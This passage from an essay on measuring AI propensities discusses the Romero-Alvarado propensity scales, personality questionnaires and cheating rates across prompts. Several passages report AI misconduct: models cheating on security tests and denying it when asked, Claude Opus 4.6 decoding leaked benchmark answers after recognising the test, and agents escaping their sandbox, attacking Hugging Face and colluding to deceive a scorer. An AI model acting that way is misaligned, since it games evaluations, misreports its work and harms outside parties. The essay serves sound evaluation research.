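| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 1.10 | 49% |

The two Llama models have the same chance of success for opposite reasons, which their success rates alone don't show. Telling both to be more careful would help Llama 3.2 but make Llama 3.3 worse.

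If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second term becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary rising curve. Capabilities are therefore a special case with no upper limit.

But the scale's fixed ends cause a problem. In another item, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. An extremely cautious model, at 3 on the scale, would presumably take the guaranteed $500, which is the right answer. Yet the item's band is −1 to 3, so the formula gives that model only a 54% chance of success. The band's upper limit is 3 only because the scale stops there. Removing the limit for such items would be an easy correction, since the formula already allows it.

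### Four propensities in twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows little about. They wrote about 350 multiple-choice items for each, keeping them easy so that failures would reflect a model's tendencies rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used a rubric for each propensity to set every item's band. The researchers then found the value of θ that best explained which items a model got right.

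They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model did the items without special instructions and again with seven prompts, each pushing it towards a level from −3 to 3.

The measured propensity usually moved as instructed. Of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, 37 had a correlation of at least 0.9 between the instructed and measured levels. Only four of the 12 models reached 0.9 for introversion, far fewer than for the other propensities. When told to be as introverted as possible, a Nemotron model from Nvidia scored 2.74, close to the extraverted end.

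### What propensities add to a forecast

Measuring a propensity is useful for prediction only if it improves forecasts on other tasks. The researchers first tested this on 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the accompanying text. A model should answer the answerable half and admit that it can't answer the rest, so ultracrepidarianism ought to affect how well it does. They trained assessors on the 18 ADeLe ratings, with and without a rating of how much ultracrepidarianism each question tolerates.

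The extra rating raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the researchers instructed the models to behave. With neutral instructions, it rose from 0.673 to 0.689. Adding the other three propensities made little further difference.

A harder test used six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, including law school admission questions and logic puzzles. It covered 12 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and left out the preference for red or blue.

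| Test | Average gain in AUROC | Models that improved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benchmarks | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| New benchmarks | 0.019 | 10 of 12 | 0.007 |

As with ADeLe's capability scales, the ratings helped mainly on benchmarks that the assessor wasn't trained on. The gain was about as large as the 0.016 that atypicality, volume and unguessability added to the other ADeLe ratings.

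The p-value overstates how certain the result is because it treats the 12 models as independent evidence, although they all took the same six benchmarks and several belong to the same family. The propensity ratings may also have captured something else about the questions, such as how ambiguous they are. Adding ratings that shouldn't matter, such as a preference for red or blue, would be a useful comparison.

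More importantly, these assessors predicted only whether a model would answer exam questions correctly. The study shows that propensities can slightly improve those predictions, but it doesn't show whether the same scales could predict which tasks will lead a model to cheat.

### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists already have well-tested questionnaires for human tendencies, which would save a lot of work if they also predicted what AI models do. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* by giving models questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then observing them on tasks involving risk-taking, stereotypes, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

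The models' self-descriptions did not reliably predict their behaviour. Where the two were linked, the link often differed from the one found in people. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour.

Training models to follow instructions made their questionnaire answers more stable and the correlations between traits more human-like. A less demanding check, such as a factor analysis of the answers alone, might therefore have suggested that the constructs worked.

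Eisenberg and colleagues found that people's survey answers barely correlated with their results on laboratory tasks but still predicted some outcomes in everyday life, perhaps because people remember how they have behaved. A language model can describe itself as careful without such memories, simply because its training data contains many descriptions of careful assistants.

Asking models about specific misconduct doesn't seem much more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

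Romero-Alvarado and colleagues infer propensities from a model's choices instead of asking the model to describe itself. However, many of their items describe an imaginary situation and ask the model to pick an option. A model that picks "admit your lack of expertise" from a list might still bluff when it has to write the answer itself.

### The same model in a different situation

Kouremetis tested models on the same tasks under three sets of instructions. As the instructions became stricter, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. An evaluator who used the average under ordinary instructions to predict the average under the strictest ones would be wrong by more than 24 percentage points.

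Four of the 22 models cheated more when told not to. A forecast that applied the correct average effect of a strict prompt would therefore predict the wrong direction of change for these four.

Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models exploited shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the best model never did. MIRI's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The models and tasks differed, so the figures don't contradict each other, but either rate would be a poor guide to how a model behaves in general.

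Tests may also miss how a model's behaviour changes when other agents are present. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. An evaluator testing one agent at a time could not have observed this kind of cooperation.

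### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a precise test result can be a poor prediction of how it behaves in real work. Suppose model A cheats in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 20% of the others, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its measured cheating rate will be 3.8%, but it will cheat 20% of the time in real work that it never mistakes for a test. More test runs would make the estimate of 3.8% more precise without moving it closer to 20%.

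The mistake can also change how models rank. If model B cheats 10% of the time whether or not it recognises a test, it will look worse than model A in testing but cheat less in actual use.

Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. MIRI describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Because the model cheated after recognising the test, and as a result of it, its cheating rate on the benchmark could overstate how often it would cheat on a client's accounts.

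### Putting the situation into the definition

One reply to these problems is to include the situation in the definition of a propensity. "Tends to cheat" is too vague to support a prediction, but an evaluator can test whether a model "tends to cheat when the answers are within reach and the instructions forbid looking at them". On the dispositional view, a propensity is this kind of relation between circumstances and behaviour, so a change in the cheating rate under stricter instructions is part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

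This makes the construct more useful but harder to measure. Suppose an evaluator describes situations with six yes-or-no features, such as whether cheating is easy and whether a person will check the work. Running each of the 64 combinations 20 times would take 1,280 runs per model. If each feature only added to or subtracted from the tendency to cheat, the evaluator could estimate the whole pattern from far fewer combinations. Four models cheated more under strict instructions, which suggests that the evaluator would at least have to estimate the effects separately for each model.

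A taxonomy could also include propensities that are too specific. A propensity to cheat on one task under one prompt would fit the test results perfectly and predict nothing else. General scales, such as how easy it is to cheat or how clearly the instructions forbid it, would be more useful because a rater could apply them to a new task, as ADeLe's raters apply demand levels to a new question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long agentic tasks and in social settings, but leave those for future work.

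Whether a task looks like a test could be another feature of the situation. An evaluator can estimate its effect only if the model fails to detect some of the tests. If the model detects them all, the evaluator will need records of real work, such as a sample of completed tax returns that an accountant has checked against the receipts.
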